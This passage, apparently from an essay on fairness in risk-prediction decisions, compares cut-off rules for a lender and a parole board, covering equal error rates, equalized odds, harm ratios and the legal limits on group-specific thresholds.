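| One cut-off at 20% | 14% | 42% | 475 | 65 | 100% |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 14% | 24% | 324 | 115 | 95% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 14% | 242 | 143 | 92% |
| Equalized odds | 35% | 35% | 593 | 77 | 83% |
| One cut-off at 28% | 6% | 6% | 100 | 190 | 87% |

People who want the stakes to decide might let the lender keep a gap of ten points, at a cost of 5% of its profit. The lender would still fail a four-fifths test, since 14% is less than four fifths of 24%. They would hold the parole board to a stricter standard, but would have to decide which one. Ruf and colleagues call for both error rates to be equal. The least harmful way to do that here is to keep about 190 people from group A in prison even though their risk is only 5%, while releasing about 85 people from group B with a risk of 25%. Compared with a single cut-off at 20%, 118 more harmless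 people stay in prison, and 12 more released prisoners commit a violent crime.

Few boards would defend that result. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also finds cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Equalising only false positive rates is more reasonable. The board would release 233 more harmless people, sparing them 233 needless years in prison, and 78 more people who commit a violent crime. By the board's own ratio, those crimes are as bad as 311 needless years, so it would have to value equality at 78 needless years or more.

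Defenders of a single threshold would choose the first row for both institutions. They would respond to the gap by checking the estimates for the 400 people in group B whose estimated risk is 25%. If heavier policing had inflated those estimates and the true risk was 18%, the same cut-off would release all 400.

People who weigh harms directly would first count the harm a refusal does to the person refused. Suppose a good borrower who is refused loses half as much as the lender loses in profit. A wrongful refusal then costs 1.5 instead of 1, and the cut-off rises to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27%. Everyone with a 25% risk gets a loan, whatever their group, and the false positive rates become almost equal. But if a default also costs the borrower 0.5, the cut-off falls to exactly 25%, and approving these people has the same expected cost as refusing them.

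The parole board could reach the last row by using the ratio of 2.6 that Philadelphia's officials used for serious crimes. Changing from 4 to 2.6 would reduce the gap in false positive rates from 28 points to less than one. It would also keep 375 fewer harmless people in prison, but lead to 125 more violent crimes. In the United States, the first and last rows carry the least legal risk, because the others need separate cut-offs by group, which fair-lending law and the Equal Protection Clause restrict when the groups are races.

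The change is this sudden only because so many people in group B have exactly the same risk. With more varied estimates, the gap would change gradually, and a higher cut-off could widen it if group B had more people at high risk. Before debating which fairness criterion to adopt, a board can see how the gap changes by recalculating the table for every ratio its members are willing to defend.
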